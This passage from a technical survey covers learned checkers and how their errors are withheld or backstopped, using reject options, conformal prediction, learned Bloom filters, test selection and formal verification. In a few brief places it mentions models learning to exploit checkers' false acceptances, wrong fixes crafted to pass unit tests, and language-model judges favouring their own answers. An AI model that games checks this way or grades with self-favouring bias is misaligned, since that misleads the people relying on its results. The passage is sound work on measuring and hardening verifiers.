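Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a model, and 44 of them use one from the Qwen family. The models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several central results come from a single run. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model and found the same three outcomes, but they used only sums and faults they designed themselves.

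The dependence on Qwen matters because these models can improve on mathematics benchmarks with almost any reward. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards, with a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that such gains don't carry over to Llama or OLMo models, and suggests that Qwen2.5 may have seen the benchmark's problems in its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

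Prior exposure may not be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that misleading rewards also helped a Llama model, though only on two types of logic task, so the match between model and task seems to matter. Whatever the explanation, Lv and colleagues' 72.02% comes from a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500, the combination where a bad reward is least likely to show in the results. Their Llama model, which collapsed at a lower noise level, may be a better guide to other models.

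The studies also cover only short tasks. Gupta and Joshi found audits of checkers for agents that carry out long series of actions, but no experiment that trained an agent on a faulty checker and measured the result.

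## Detecting and withholding doubtful verdicts

A learned checker's errors tend to cluster near its decision boundary, so a system can try to recognise the cases where the checker is likely to be wrong and withhold its verdicts on them. The remaining verdicts then have a lower error rate than the checker as a whole. The drawback depends on how the system handles the withheld cases, which it may send to the exact checker or resolve with a cautious default.

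Statisticians call withholding doubtful verdicts "classification with a reject option". The name is awkward for checkers, because rejecting a case normally means failing it. Here, "withholding" a verdict means that the system neither passes nor fails the case.

### Chow's rule

In early research on character recognition, C. K. Chow worked out when a system should withhold a verdict. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a right one, and c for withholding. The average penalty for giving the more probable verdict is then the probability that it is wrong, so the system should withhold whenever that probability is c or more. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system passes a case that is more than 80% likely to be good, fails one that is less than 20% likely to be good, and withholds in between. If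 c is above one half, the system never withholds, because the more probable of two verdicts is wrong at most half the time.

The same reasoning works when the two kinds of error have different costs. If p is the probability that a case is good, then the system should

- pass it if p > 1 − (cost of withholding ÷ cost of a false acceptance)
- fail it if p < cost of withholding ÷ cost of a false rejection
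- withhold otherwise.

If the penalty is 1 for withholding a verdict, 5 for a false rejection and 1,000 for a false acceptance, the system passes a case only when p, the probability that it should pass, is above 99.9%, and fails it when p is below 20%.

Withholding more verdicts removes more errors, but with diminishing returns. A checker with a 1% error rate might be wrong on 50% of the hardest 1% of cases, 10% of the next 4%, and 0.1% of the rest. Withholding the hardest 1% halves the error rate among the remaining verdicts to 0.5% and catches one error for every two verdicts withheld. Withholding the next 4% as well lowers the error rate to 0.1%, but catches only one error for every ten additional verdicts withheld. Under Chow's rule, the second step is worthwhile only if withholding a verdict does less than a tenth as much harm as an error.

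However, the rule needs the true probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to know exactly in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does badly when the estimated probabilities are far off. The exact checker's verdict on a given state is fixed, so the probability can only mean the share of good cases among those that the learned checker treats alike, for example by giving them the same output.

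A network's output looks like such a probability but usually isn't one. Bortolussi and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the gap between the network's outputs for the two verdicts predicted its errors poorly, because the network was overconfident on cases it got wrong. They used conformal prediction instead.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction compares the network's output for a new case with its outputs for cases whose correct verdicts are known, rather than relying on the new output alone.

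1. Set aside some labelled cases that played no part in training, say 999. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the network's output for the correct verdict. A confident correct verdict scores near 0 and a confident error scores near 1.
3. Take a new case and score each possible verdict as if it were correct. If the network's output is 0.97 for "good" and 0.03 for "bad", then "good" scores 0.03 and "bad" scores 0.97.
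4. Find the p-value of each verdict, which is the share of scores at least as high as its own, counting the new case itself. Suppose 79 calibration scores are at least 0.03, and one is at least 0.97. The p-values are then 80/1,000 = 8% for "good" and 2/1,000 = 0.2% for "bad".
5. Choose an error level ε, and keep every verdict whose p-value is above it.

The verdicts that remain form a set, and its size depends on ε.

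| Error level ε | Verdict set | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | good, bad | neither verdict can be ruled out |
| 1% | good | a usable verdict |
| 10% | empty | neither verdict is typical enough |

The set contains the correct verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, however bad the network is, if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable. This means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The score of the new case's correct verdict is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. With ε = 1%, the procedure drops the correct verdict only if its score is among the top ten, which happens at most 1% of the time.

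The guarantee limits the error rate across all the sets, including those that contain both verdicts and so can't be used. If ε = 1% and only 20% of cases get a single verdict, up to 5% of those verdicts could be wrong. The guarantee still holds for a bad network, but many of its sets will contain both verdicts.

A 95% guarantee adds little to a monitor that is already right more than 99% of the time. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) set ε, the rate at which prediction sets may miss the correct verdict, at 5% for a helicopter monitor that was 99.63% accurate. The sets contained the correct verdict in 95.03% of cases, and exactly 95.03% of the sets had one member. The simplest explanation is that all the other sets were empty and that they included every case the monitor got wrong. An engineer who wants the guarantee to improve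 on the monitor's accuracy has to set ε below the monitor's error rate.

Two further measures do not require choosing ε. The credibility of a verdict is the larger of the two p-values, and its confidence is 1 minus the smaller one. In the example, "good" has a credibility of 8% and a confidence of 99.8%. The set has exactly one member for any ε from 0.2% up to 8%, so when both measures are high, the set contains a single verdict over a wide range of ε.

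### A second classifier that looks for errors

In neural predictive monitoring, Bortolussi and colleagues used a second classifier to learn from the network's errors how much confidence and credibility is enough to accept a verdict. For most systems, they trained the network on about 14,000 labelled states and kept about 6,000 for calibration. They computed the confidence and credibility of each calibration state, leaving that state out of the comparison, and recorded whether the network had classified it correctly. They then trained a support vector machine to separate the errors from the correct verdicts using those two numbers.

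Errors are so rare that a second classifier trained only for accuracy could learn to trust every verdict. The training prevents this by penalizing a missed error more than a needlessly withheld verdict, in proportion to how rare errors are. With 20 errors among 6,000 states, the penalty is 150 for a missed error and about 0.5 for a needlessly withheld verdict. An adjustable factor makes the rule stricter or more lenient.

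The table shows their results on 10,000 test states per system, averaged over five training runs. The last column follows from the others.

| System | Accuracy | Errors | Errors detected | Verdicts withheld | Withheld per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.55% | 45 | 100% | 5.37% | 12 |
| Artificial pancreas | 99.64% | 36 | 100% | 4.97% | 14 |
| Cruise controller | 99.88% | 12 | 100% | 3.63% | 30 |
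| Three water tanks | 99.81% | 19 | 100% | 4.40% | 23 |
| Helicopter | 99.43% | 57 | 97.21% | 6.12% | 11 |
| Spiking neuron | 99.79% | 21 | 100% | 3.95% | 19 |

On average, the second classifier detected 99.53% of the networks' errors while withholding 4.7% of all verdicts. Withholding the same share at random would catch only 4.7% of the errors. Still, about 14 of every 15 withheld verdicts were correct. This share was highest for the cruise controller, whose network was the most accurate. Bortolussi and colleagues note that an accurate network leaves the second classifier few errors to learn from. At the cruise controller's error rate, 6,000 calibration states would contain only about seven errors.

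In this design, confidence and credibility both depend on a single number, the network's output for the predicted verdict (apart from a random tie-break), because the outputs for the two verdicts add up to 1. The second classifier can therefore learn only which ranges of that output are unreliable. The gap between the two outputs, which had worked badly before, contains the same information, so the improvement must come from choosing a better cutoff. Converting outputs to p-values presumably makes a good cutoff easier to find, because an accurate network's outputs crowd together near 0 and 1, and ranking spreads them out.

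### The Bayesian alternative

Bortolussi and colleagues also tried Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution instead of being fixed. Sampling 100 sets of weights gives 100 outputs for each state, and disagreement among the outputs indicates uncertainty. A second classifier, also Bayesian, used the mean and variance of those outputs to decide which verdicts to withhold. Computing the distribution over weights exactly is infeasible, so they compared two approximations, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

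| Average over six systems | Conformal | Variational | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.68% | 98.95% | 98.3% |
| Errors detected | 99.5% | 86% | 95–96% |
| Verdicts withheld | 4.7% | 5.2% | 10–12% |
| Undetected errors per 10,000 states | 0.3 | about 14 | about 8 |

(The ranges are there because the averages in the paper's text differ slightly from those its table implies.)

The conformal version had the best results in every row of the table and was also easier to use. When the researchers added training data for the water tanks without retuning the Monte Carlo version, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 91.9% and its detection rate from 97% to 53%. Retuning restored both. The researchers attribute the weaker Bayesian results to several layers of approximation, and expect the Bayesian approach to do better with noisy or incomplete observations.

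### What a perfect detection rate leaves open

On five of the six systems, the second classifier caught every error in the test. This is limited evidence of its detection rate, because only the errors among the 10,000 test states count toward that rate. The average cruise-control run had 12 errors. If that run is treated as a single test, a second classifier that detects only 78% of errors would still have a 5% chance of catching all 12. For the pendulum, with 45 errors, the corresponding detection rate is 94%.

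Similarly, by the rule of three, finding no undetected errors in 10,000 states is consistent with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000 among all states. The cruise-control network made 12 errors in 10,000 before any verdicts were withheld, so the test shows only that withholding cut the rate at least fourfold. If the monitor gives ten verdicts a second and meets the same mix of states as in the test, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 11 undetected errors an hour.

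Showing that the detection rate is at least 99% would take about 300 errors, all caught. At 12 errors per 10,000 states, finding that many requires about 250,000 labelled states, or more than two and a half days of dReal's time. The more accurate the network, the longer it takes to establish how well the system catches its remaining errors. (An engineer who cares mainly about false acceptances needs more labels still, because these figures count both kinds of error.)

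### Retraining on the withheld cases

Withheld cases show where the network needs more training data. Bortolussi and colleagues used them for active learning, in which the current model helps to choose the next cases to label. Credibility varied a lot from one training run to the next, so they first enlarged the calibration set with withheld states from a pool of 50,000, which made the later choice of states more precise. They then drew a separate pool of 100,000 unlabelled states, had the oracle label only those whose verdicts the system would withhold, divided these between the training and calibration sets, and retrained both classifiers. One round took about an hour for the cruise controller, mostly for labelling.

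A single round raised the average accuracy from 99.68% to 99.82%. The share of withheld verdicts fell from 3.46–6.75% across the systems to 0.51–4.52%. The second classifier still caught every test error except on the helicopter. Adding the same number of randomly chosen states brought little improvement, so the benefit came from choosing the right states.

The conformal guarantee doesn't survive active learning, although the researchers' own papers disagree about this. The proof requires the calibration cases to resemble the new cases that the monitor will judge, and after active learning the calibration set contains too many difficult ones. Cairoli and colleagues say in the 2021 study that the guarantee is lost, but Bortolussi and colleagues argue that it survives because the new training and calibration states come from the same distribution.

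Measured coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct verdict, nevertheless rose from about 95% to 97% or more. The 2021 study attributes this to better accuracy, but for a model of two coupled oscillators, coverage rose from 95.7% to 98.0% while accuracy fell from 99.19% to 99.10%. A likelier reason is that difficult calibration cases have high scores, which raise the p-values of new cases and leave fewer sets empty. The resulting error is in the safe direction for coverage, but it means that ε no longer matches the actual error level.

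### States that arrive in sequence

Exchangeability also fails in ordinary use, because a running system's successive states depend on each other. The 2021 study tested the effect of this dependence using overlapping stretches of long trajectories, with a monitor that received only noisy and incomplete readings. Coverage stayed between about 93% and 96%, close to the intended 95%, and the researchers concluded that the guarantee holds in practice.

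Coverage close to the target didn't mean that the accepted verdicts were reliable. For the spiking neuron, the version that first reconstructs the system's state had coverage of 95.01%, almost exactly as intended, and was 90.4% accurate. The second classifier withheld 27% of its verdicts, including 82% of the wrong ones. The remaining errors made up about 1.7% of all verdicts, or 2.4% of those accepted.

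### Guarantees for each kind of case

A guarantee that holds on average can still allow the checker to fail on every case that matters. If 1% of states are bad, a monitor that always returns "good" has 99% coverage and meets the guarantee for ε = 1% without ever detecting a bad state. *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025) warns about this problem in systems that rarely fail.

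The remedy is to calibrate each verdict separately, computing the p-value of "bad" only from bad calibration cases and the p-value of "good" only from good ones. As Cairoli and colleagues explain in their 2023 tutorial, the guarantee then holds for each class. For a learned checker, this is much more useful than a guarantee that holds only on average across classes. A bad case can get the single verdict "good" only if the procedure has dropped "bad" from its set, which happens with probability at most ε. So if the system passes a case only on a single "good", its false-acceptance rate is at most ε.

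A small ε requires many bad calibration cases. With n of them, the p-value of "bad" is never below 1/(n + 1), so at ε = 0.1% no case can get a set containing only "good" if there are fewer than 999. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for any one set can differ from ε. With 6,000 bad calibration cases and ε = 1%, the procedure will usually drop "bad" from the sets of between 0.7% and 1.4% of bad cases.

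Separate calibration can also leave more cases undecided. In the 2025 study of systems with random behaviour, monitors predict a range for the margin by which the system will meet or miss its requirement. A range that includes zero gives no clear verdict. Under ordinary calibration, the ranges contained the true margin at very different rates for satisfying and violating runs. Calibrating the two kinds of run separately largely corrected this, but where violations were rare, the ranges became wider and more of them included zero.

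No method can provide a guarantee for every individual state from a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution, as the 2025 study notes. The study approximates such a guarantee by giving more weight to calibration states near the current one (the ten nearest in its experiments). This made coverage much more even across states, but the monitor has to recalibrate for every new state, while ordinary calibration happens in advance.

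Predictions can also be calibrated separately for each type of behaviour. A car approaching a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight on, and good predictions for the common manoeuvres can hide bad ones for a rare manoeuvre. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, train a generative model to simulate possible trajectories, sort these by manoeuvre and calibrate a range for each. In four case studies, these ranges were much narrower than a single range for all manoeuvres. The method needs calibration examples of every manoeuvre, so it cannot calibrate a range for one that the designers left out.

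### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

Withholding works when the checker assigns low confidence to the cases it gets wrong. But a network can assign high confidence to a wrong verdict, especially on inputs unlike any in its training data. Bortolussi and colleagues describe credibility as a measure of whether a state belongs to the training distribution, but they compute it from the network's output alone. An unfamiliar state with an output of 0.9999 therefore gets the same high credibility as a familiar state with that output, and the system uses the verdict.

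Some changes do show up as uncertainty. When the 2021 study increased the noise in the water-tank readings, the system withheld more verdicts, and the study suggests using such a rise as a warning sign. But as accuracy dropped, the system also detected a smaller share of its errors.

The 2023 tutorial describes a correction for known changes in the mix of inputs, which gives more weight to calibration cases of the kinds that have become more common. It doesn't work for kinds of input missing from the calibration set. A Bayesian network should in principle be less certain where it had no training data, but according to the tutorial, its uncertainty estimates depend on the chosen prior and carry no guarantee of their own. Bortolussi and colleagues also mention a drone monitor that applies verification tools to the network itself to find regions where it might accept unsafe states. Those tools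 work only for certain types of network and scale poorly.

### Language-model judges that abstain

A language model that grades answers can also abstain. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) uses physicians' annotations to study agreement, bias and abstention in such models. It warns that models may favour their own answers, which can distort comparisons between models even when overall agreement with people looks high. This bias is hard to catch through abstention, because there is no obvious reason for a model to be less certain when it grades an answer it favours.

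The natural rule for a panel of judges is to withhold any verdict on which they disagree. For Kohli's nine frontier models, this would have cut the majority vote's error rate by about two-thirds, to 9.1%, but left the errors that all nine shared.

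## Keeping an exact check behind the classifier

Withholding doubtful verdicts doesn't catch the errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. An exact backstop, meaning an exact check of some or all of the classifier's verdicts, can catch them. If it checks every verdict of one kind, it removes all the errors among those verdicts, however confident the classifier was.

### A filter that never misses a key

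A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set, such as a list of known malicious web addresses. To build one, a program starts with a row of bits, all 0. It runs each member of the set (each key) through several hash functions, which pick seemingly random positions in the row, and changes the bits there to 1. To test an item, the program looks up that item's positions. If any of the bits is 0, the item is certainly not a key. If all are 1, the filter accepts the item, although other keys may have set those bits by coincidence.

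A Bloom filter makes false acceptances but no false rejections. This suits its usual purpose of screening queries before a slower exact lookup, since a false acceptance causes one unnecessary lookup, while a false rejection would hide a stored key. With 8 bits per key and the best number of hash functions, about 2.1% of non-keys pass. Each further bit per key multiplies that rate by 0.6185.

Mitzenmacher (2019), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching*, analysed a version that puts a classifier in front.

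1. Train a classifier to tell keys from non-keys, and choose a threshold for its score.
2. Run the classifier on every key, and store the keys that score below the threshold in a small ordinary Bloom filter, the backup filter.
3. Accept a query if its score reaches the threshold. Otherwise, return the backup filter's answer.

This design has no false rejections either. The set of keys is finite and known, so before the first query arrives, the builder can list every key the classifier misses. The backup filter holds all of these keys, and a Bloom filter never rejects a key it holds.

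False acceptances can come from either part. Let F_p be the share of non-key queries that the classifier accepts, F_n the share of keys that it misses, and b the size of the backup filter in bits per key of the whole set. The backup filter stores only a share F_n of the keys, so each stored key gets b ÷ F_n bits, and

false-acceptance rate = F_p + (1 − F_p) × 0.6185^(b ÷ F_n)

The classifier in Mitzenmacher's example has an F_p of 1% and an F_n of 50%. It would be useless as a checker on its own, because it misses half the keys. Suppose it takes up 3 of the 8 bits per key, which leaves 5 for the backup filter. The backup filter stores only the half of the keys that the classifier misses, so each stored key gets 10 bits. It accepts 0.8% of the non-keys that reach it, and the total false positive rate is 1.8%, compared with 2.1% for an ordinary filter of the same size.

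A bigger backup filter can't push the rate below F_p, because it never sees what the classifier accepts. Mitzenmacher's remedy is to place another Bloom filter in front of the classifier, so that most non-keys never reach it. With 8 bits per key for the two filters, not counting the classifier, this "sandwich" cuts the false-acceptance rate from about 1.0% to 0.5%. (The paper gives the backup filter 6 of those bits. Its own formula puts the best size at about 4.8, which would bring the rate down to 0.43%.)

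### The same filter with different queries

An ordinary Bloom filter has practically the same false-acceptance rate for any set of distinct queries, provided that whoever chose them didn't know the hash functions. The learned version loses this property. Mitzenmacher illustrates it with 1,000 keys among the whole numbers below a million. Half of the keys lie between 1,000 and 2,000 and the rest are scattered, and the classifier accepts everything between 1,000 and 2,000. That range contains about 500 non-keys, so the classifier wrongly accepts about 0.05% of queries drawn from all the numbers, 0.5% of queries below 100,000, and every non-key query between 1,000 and 2,000. (The paper's figures for the first two cases are less than half as large, which looks like a slip.)

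Queries that resemble the keys are common in practice. A harmless web address that someone chooses to check may well look like a malicious one. In an earlier note, *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018), Mitzenmacher points out that an adversary who knows the keys can design items that look like them without access to the classifier. The sandwich limits the damage because even queries that always fool the classifier must get past the first filter. With the best split of the 8 bits, about a fifth of them would get past it.

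The backup filter guarantees no false negatives for any set of queries, but the false positive rate still depends on the queries, as it does for any learned checker.

### Why open-ended inputs can't have such a list

The backup filter works because someone can run the classifier on every key. For the cruise controller, the keys correspond to the bad states, and there are infinitely many of those. Even a coarse grid with 1,000 values for each of the three variables has a billion points. At 0.9 seconds per point, dReal would take about 28 years to check them all, and the check would still miss the states between them. Proofs and programs can be arbitrarily long, so nobody can list all of them either.

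An engineer can still store the errors found in testing. That corrects the classifier on those inputs but not on nearby ones, and a running system will almost never return to exactly the same state. The list may also never be complete, as with the powertrain network, where the search kept finding new false acceptances.

The guarantee is available for finite problems small enough to enumerate, such as the chess endgames covered by tablebases. For these endgames, a learned checker with a list of exceptions would be a way to compress the table.

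### The cost of checking only the withheld cases

For open-ended inputs, the common design sends the withheld verdicts to the exact checker and uses the rest. The average time per case is

learned checker's time + share withheld × exact checker's time

For the cruise controller, the learned verdict takes 2 ms, the exact one from dReal takes 900 ms, and the system withholds 3.63% of learned verdicts. Running dReal only on the withheld cases gives an average of 2 + 0.0363 × 900, or about 35 ms, which is 26 times faster than running it on every state. dReal accounts for about 33 of those 35 ms, so withholding fewer verdicts can save more time than speeding up the classifier. At 0.51%, the lowest share that Bortolussi and colleagues reached on any system after retraining, the average would be under 7 ms.

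The average is the right figure for screening a large batch of cases overnight, but it can be misleading for a controller that needs a verdict every 100 ms, because each withheld case still takes 900 ms. Withheld states also tend to follow one another, since a car close to the decision boundary will probably still be close to it at the next step. One second near the boundary could produce ten exact checks, which take nine seconds to run. A real-time system therefore needs a cautious default for withheld cases, such as switching to the verified controller, and can use the exact checker only to decide when to switch back. The 0.9 seconds may also be too low, because it is an average over all states and exact solvers often take longest on borderline cases.

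The exact checker does not run on accepted verdicts, so errors among them remain. In the helicopter test, between one and two errors per 10,000 states went unchecked, and a faster or more precise exact checker would not have caught them.

### Checking every verdict of one kind

Relative to the exact checker, a backstop that covers every acceptance removes all false acceptances, and one that covers every rejection removes all false rejections. The added time depends on how often the classifier gives the verdict being checked. The table assumes a 1% error rate for both kinds of case and uses the cruise controller's times.

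| Verdicts that the exact checker repeats | Errors removed | Average time if 1% of cases are good | Average time if 99% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every acceptance | all false acceptances | 20 ms | 884 ms |
| Every rejection | all false rejections | 884 ms | 20 ms |
| Withheld verdicts only (3.63%) | errors among those | 35 ms | 35 ms |

When good candidates are rare, a classifier accepts few candidates, so an exact check can remove the false acceptances with little computation. In materials screening, for example, the best model in *Matbench Discovery* classified about 37,000 of 215,488 crystals as stable. Running DFT on only those would save 83% of the calculations and remove every crystal that is unstable according to DFT. However, the published accuracy implies that the model rejected about 13% of the stable crystals, and nobody would look at those again.

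Most inputs to a runtime monitor are acceptable, whereas most candidates in screening are not. Running the exact checker on the monitor's rejections therefore takes little computation, but it removes only false rejections, which only cause unnecessary braking. Removing false acceptances would require running the checker almost all the time. This is the main reason exact backstops help much more in screening than in control.

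### Running only the tests that are likely to fail

Software companies run the exact check at a later stage. When a programmer submits a change to a large codebase, running every test that the change might affect can take too much computing time. Facebook's *Predictive test selection* describes a classifier that estimates how likely each test is to fail on a given change, which the company had been using for more than a year by 2018. The system runs the tests with the highest estimates and skips the others. Skipping a test amounts to accepting a prediction that it would pass, so a skipped test that would have failed is a false acceptance.

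The classifier is a set of decision trees, trained on the results of past changes. Facebook required it to catch at least one failing test for more than 99.9% of faulty changes, and it did so by selecting a third of the tests that depended on the modified code. Catching a faulty change is easier than predicting every test's result, because a faulty change often breaks several tests and the classifier needs to select only one of them. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a later Facebook study, gives a looser figure for the company's mobile code, at least a 99% chance of selecting a test that would have detected the fault.

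These rates are acceptable partly because every change still goes through exhaustive testing before it reaches users. A false acceptance lets a fault into the shared code for a while, where it disrupts other engineers' work, but the full test run can still stop it from reaching users. The saving presumably comes from covering many changes in one full run.

Flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably on the same code, can make the training labels wrong. Facebook reran failed tests while collecting its training data to separate real failures from flaky ones. Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, found that over 90% of 1,065 test failures in one open-source program were flaky.

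Past failures have another weakness as training data. Jungwirth and colleagues studied three projects (BMW's autonomous-driving software, the code-analysis tool Teamscale and the development platform GitLab) and found that 39% of the failing tests had no earlier failure on record. They instead trained a classifier on records of which tests and code programmers had edited in the same commit. They scored each method by how early it ranked the failing tests, with random order getting about 0.5 and a perfect order nearly 1. The new classifier scored 0.86 to 0.91 on the three projects, and one trained on past failures scored 0.93 to 0.98. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the failure-trained classifier got much worse on every project, while the new one got only slightly worse.

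The new classifier's worst errors again formed a recognisable group. It did worse than random order on two BMW commits. In both cases, the failing test covered a large part of the codebase and had not changed during the period. A classifier that learns from joint edits has no data on such a test, so a team could run all tests of that type every time.

### A small model behind a rule-based checker

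Strict rules can also come first, with a learned checker behind them. This suits rule-based answer checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. An engineer can therefore keep the answers the rules accept and have a small language model recheck those they reject. A model trained with such false rejections corrected scored 54.5, compared with 51.8 without the correction.

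This saves computation because the language model checks only some of the answers. But those include nearly all the wrong ones, so its false acceptances carry over almost in full to the combined system. In one study that Gupta and Joshi report, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers to MATH-500 problems and accepted no wrong ones, for a Youden index J of 0.90. A language-model judge in the same study accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If the judge has the same error rates on the answers that the rules reject, running it after them would cut false rejections to 1.7% but raise false acceptances from zero to 33.6%, and J would fall to 0.65.

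The second look raises J only if the judge accepts fewer than about 9% of the wrong answers. The requirement is probably stricter in training, because a model can learn to exploit false acceptances.

### Verdicts that come with a certificate

Some verdicts are hard to reach but easy to check. Finding values that satisfy a logical formula can take years, but substituting proposed values into the formula takes a moment. The values are a certificate, which is evidence that a fast exact procedure can check. If a network predicts "satisfiable" and also outputs values that satisfy the formula, those values prove the verdict regardless of the network's error rate.

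A verdict of "unsatisfiable" has no such short certificate in general. It means that every possible setting fails. Solvers can write out a proof, but most are based on resolution, a proof system in which some families of formulas need proofs whose length grows exponentially. Many other hard problems have the same asymmetry, but in linear programming a short calculation can confirm either that a solution exists or that none does.

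An engineer can eliminate errors in whichever verdict, acceptance or rejection, has a certificate that is easy to check. For a proof checker, that verdict is acceptance. A language model's guesses can be wildly wrong without causing a false acceptance, because only a complete proof passes. For a hybrid system, it is rejection, because one trajectory into the unsafe region shows that a state is bad, whereas showing that it is good requires an argument about all its trajectories. Barrier certificates and similar functions can supply that argument, but someone has to find one, and checking it requires a solver. A monitor can therefore confirm its alarms more easily than its all-clears.

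### Stopping an exact optimizer early

In optimization, proving that a solution is the best can take about as long as finding it. A mixed-integer program is a problem of finding the cheapest solution when some of the variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether to open each warehouse. Exact solvers track the cost of the best solution so far and a lower bound that no solution can beat, and they stop when the two meet. In *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, Clarke and Stellato (2026) show a power-grid problem for which the solver found the best solution after about 57 seconds and then spent roughly another minute proving that there was none better.

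A trained neural network estimates, from the solver's progress, how far the current solution is from the best one. The solver stops when this estimate falls below a threshold set by conformal prediction.

1. Solve 100 fresh problems to the end, recording the network's estimates along the way.
2. Find the highest threshold at which at least 96 of the 100 would have stopped with a solution within 0.1% of the best.
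3. Use that threshold for new problems from the same source.

A run on a new problem then ends within 0.1% of the best with probability at least 96/101, just over 95%. The guarantee covers the whole run, even though the solver calls the network many times, because the calibration also used whole runs. Like other conformal guarantees, it is an average over possible calibration sets, so with 100 calibration problems, an unlucky set could leave the true success rate at around 91%.

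On five of six families of problems, the method cut the solving time of Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, by 66% to 95%. On the sixth it saved only 8%, because Gurobi finds the proof soon after the solution. Clarke and Stellato ran Gurobi on a single thread and without its usual simplification step, so the savings in ordinary use may differ. The method also needs hundreds of problems that the solver has already finished, so it can't help with problems the solver can't finish.

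The 5% failure rate is higher than the 1% discussed so far, but it affects only the claim that the solution is within 0.1% of the best, which depends on the network. The solution still satisfies all the constraints, and an independent program can confirm that. The solver's lower bound is also still valid when it stops, so the user knows the maximum gap between the solution and the best one.

### Exact checkers that make mistakes

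All these designs rely on the exact checker being correct, but many of the programs used as exact checkers are much less exact than the name suggests.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits rule-based programs that grade mathematical answers and reports that they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten reference answers. With the default settings of Math-Verify, 93% of the wrongful rejections came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Two configurations of that library gave different verdicts on half of the rewrites.

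The overall rates also mix different faults. A checker that scored 87.3% was right about every rewrite that it judged, but it crashed or gave no verdict on the rest. A simple retry with another program would fix most of that. The same checker accepted answers that were off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, because it allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000. (Real answers don't contain these rewrites in equal numbers, so none of the rates is an error rate in use.)

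Unit tests are exact, but they check only that a program gives the expected outputs on the chosen inputs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker searching for wrong fixes that pass the tests found them for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug-fixing tasks. Having language models write additional tests didn't solve the problem, because 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct fix.

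A backstop made of such tests has the same errors they do. If the exact checker is wrong about 5% of cases, raising the classifier's agreement with it from 99% to 99.9% matters little.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof may not fully avoid this problem. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but the statement it checks may be weaker than the user thinks.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes postconditions, which are conditions a method's result must meet, and the verifier tries to prove them. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval tasks, following an earlier team's published method. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all, so the verifier had proved properties such as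 termination, but not that the output was correct. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

The 1.9% figure is not as bad as it looks. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition, and the earlier method's example prompt contained no such definition to imitate. Most of the programs were also correct, since 92.6% of all those written passed the ordinary tests, but the acceptance rate wasn't evidence that they were.

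A second experiment required every part of every program to have a postcondition tied to a specification. Fully verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests 11.5% of the time on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. The most likely cause is a specification that is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate this with a method that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a non-negative result, a method that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. Some of the failures may instead come from translating Dafny into Rust, or from mistakes in the hidden tests.

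Passing the tests doesn't show that the specification is good either. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests. A further check turned each postcondition into a small program and tested whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Only 41% of the 1,316 passed the full set of checks, including this one.

### Detecting empty statements

Engineers who check hardware and software models have known about the extreme case for decades and call it vacuity. The standard example, which *LASA* (2025) repeats, is the rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A system that never receives a request satisfies this rule, even if it would never grant one. A model checker can detect this by replacing the grant condition with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, the condition made no difference. According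 to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now do this routinely.

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 hand-written rules for denying access to data, using an exact check to confirm that a rule never blocks a permitted request. Twelve of the rules passed trivially because they applied to no request. One of these restricted "registered private receivers" in a system where every private receiver was unregistered. Counting the requests that each rule covers exposes such cases, and the check can count them in the same pass through the data.

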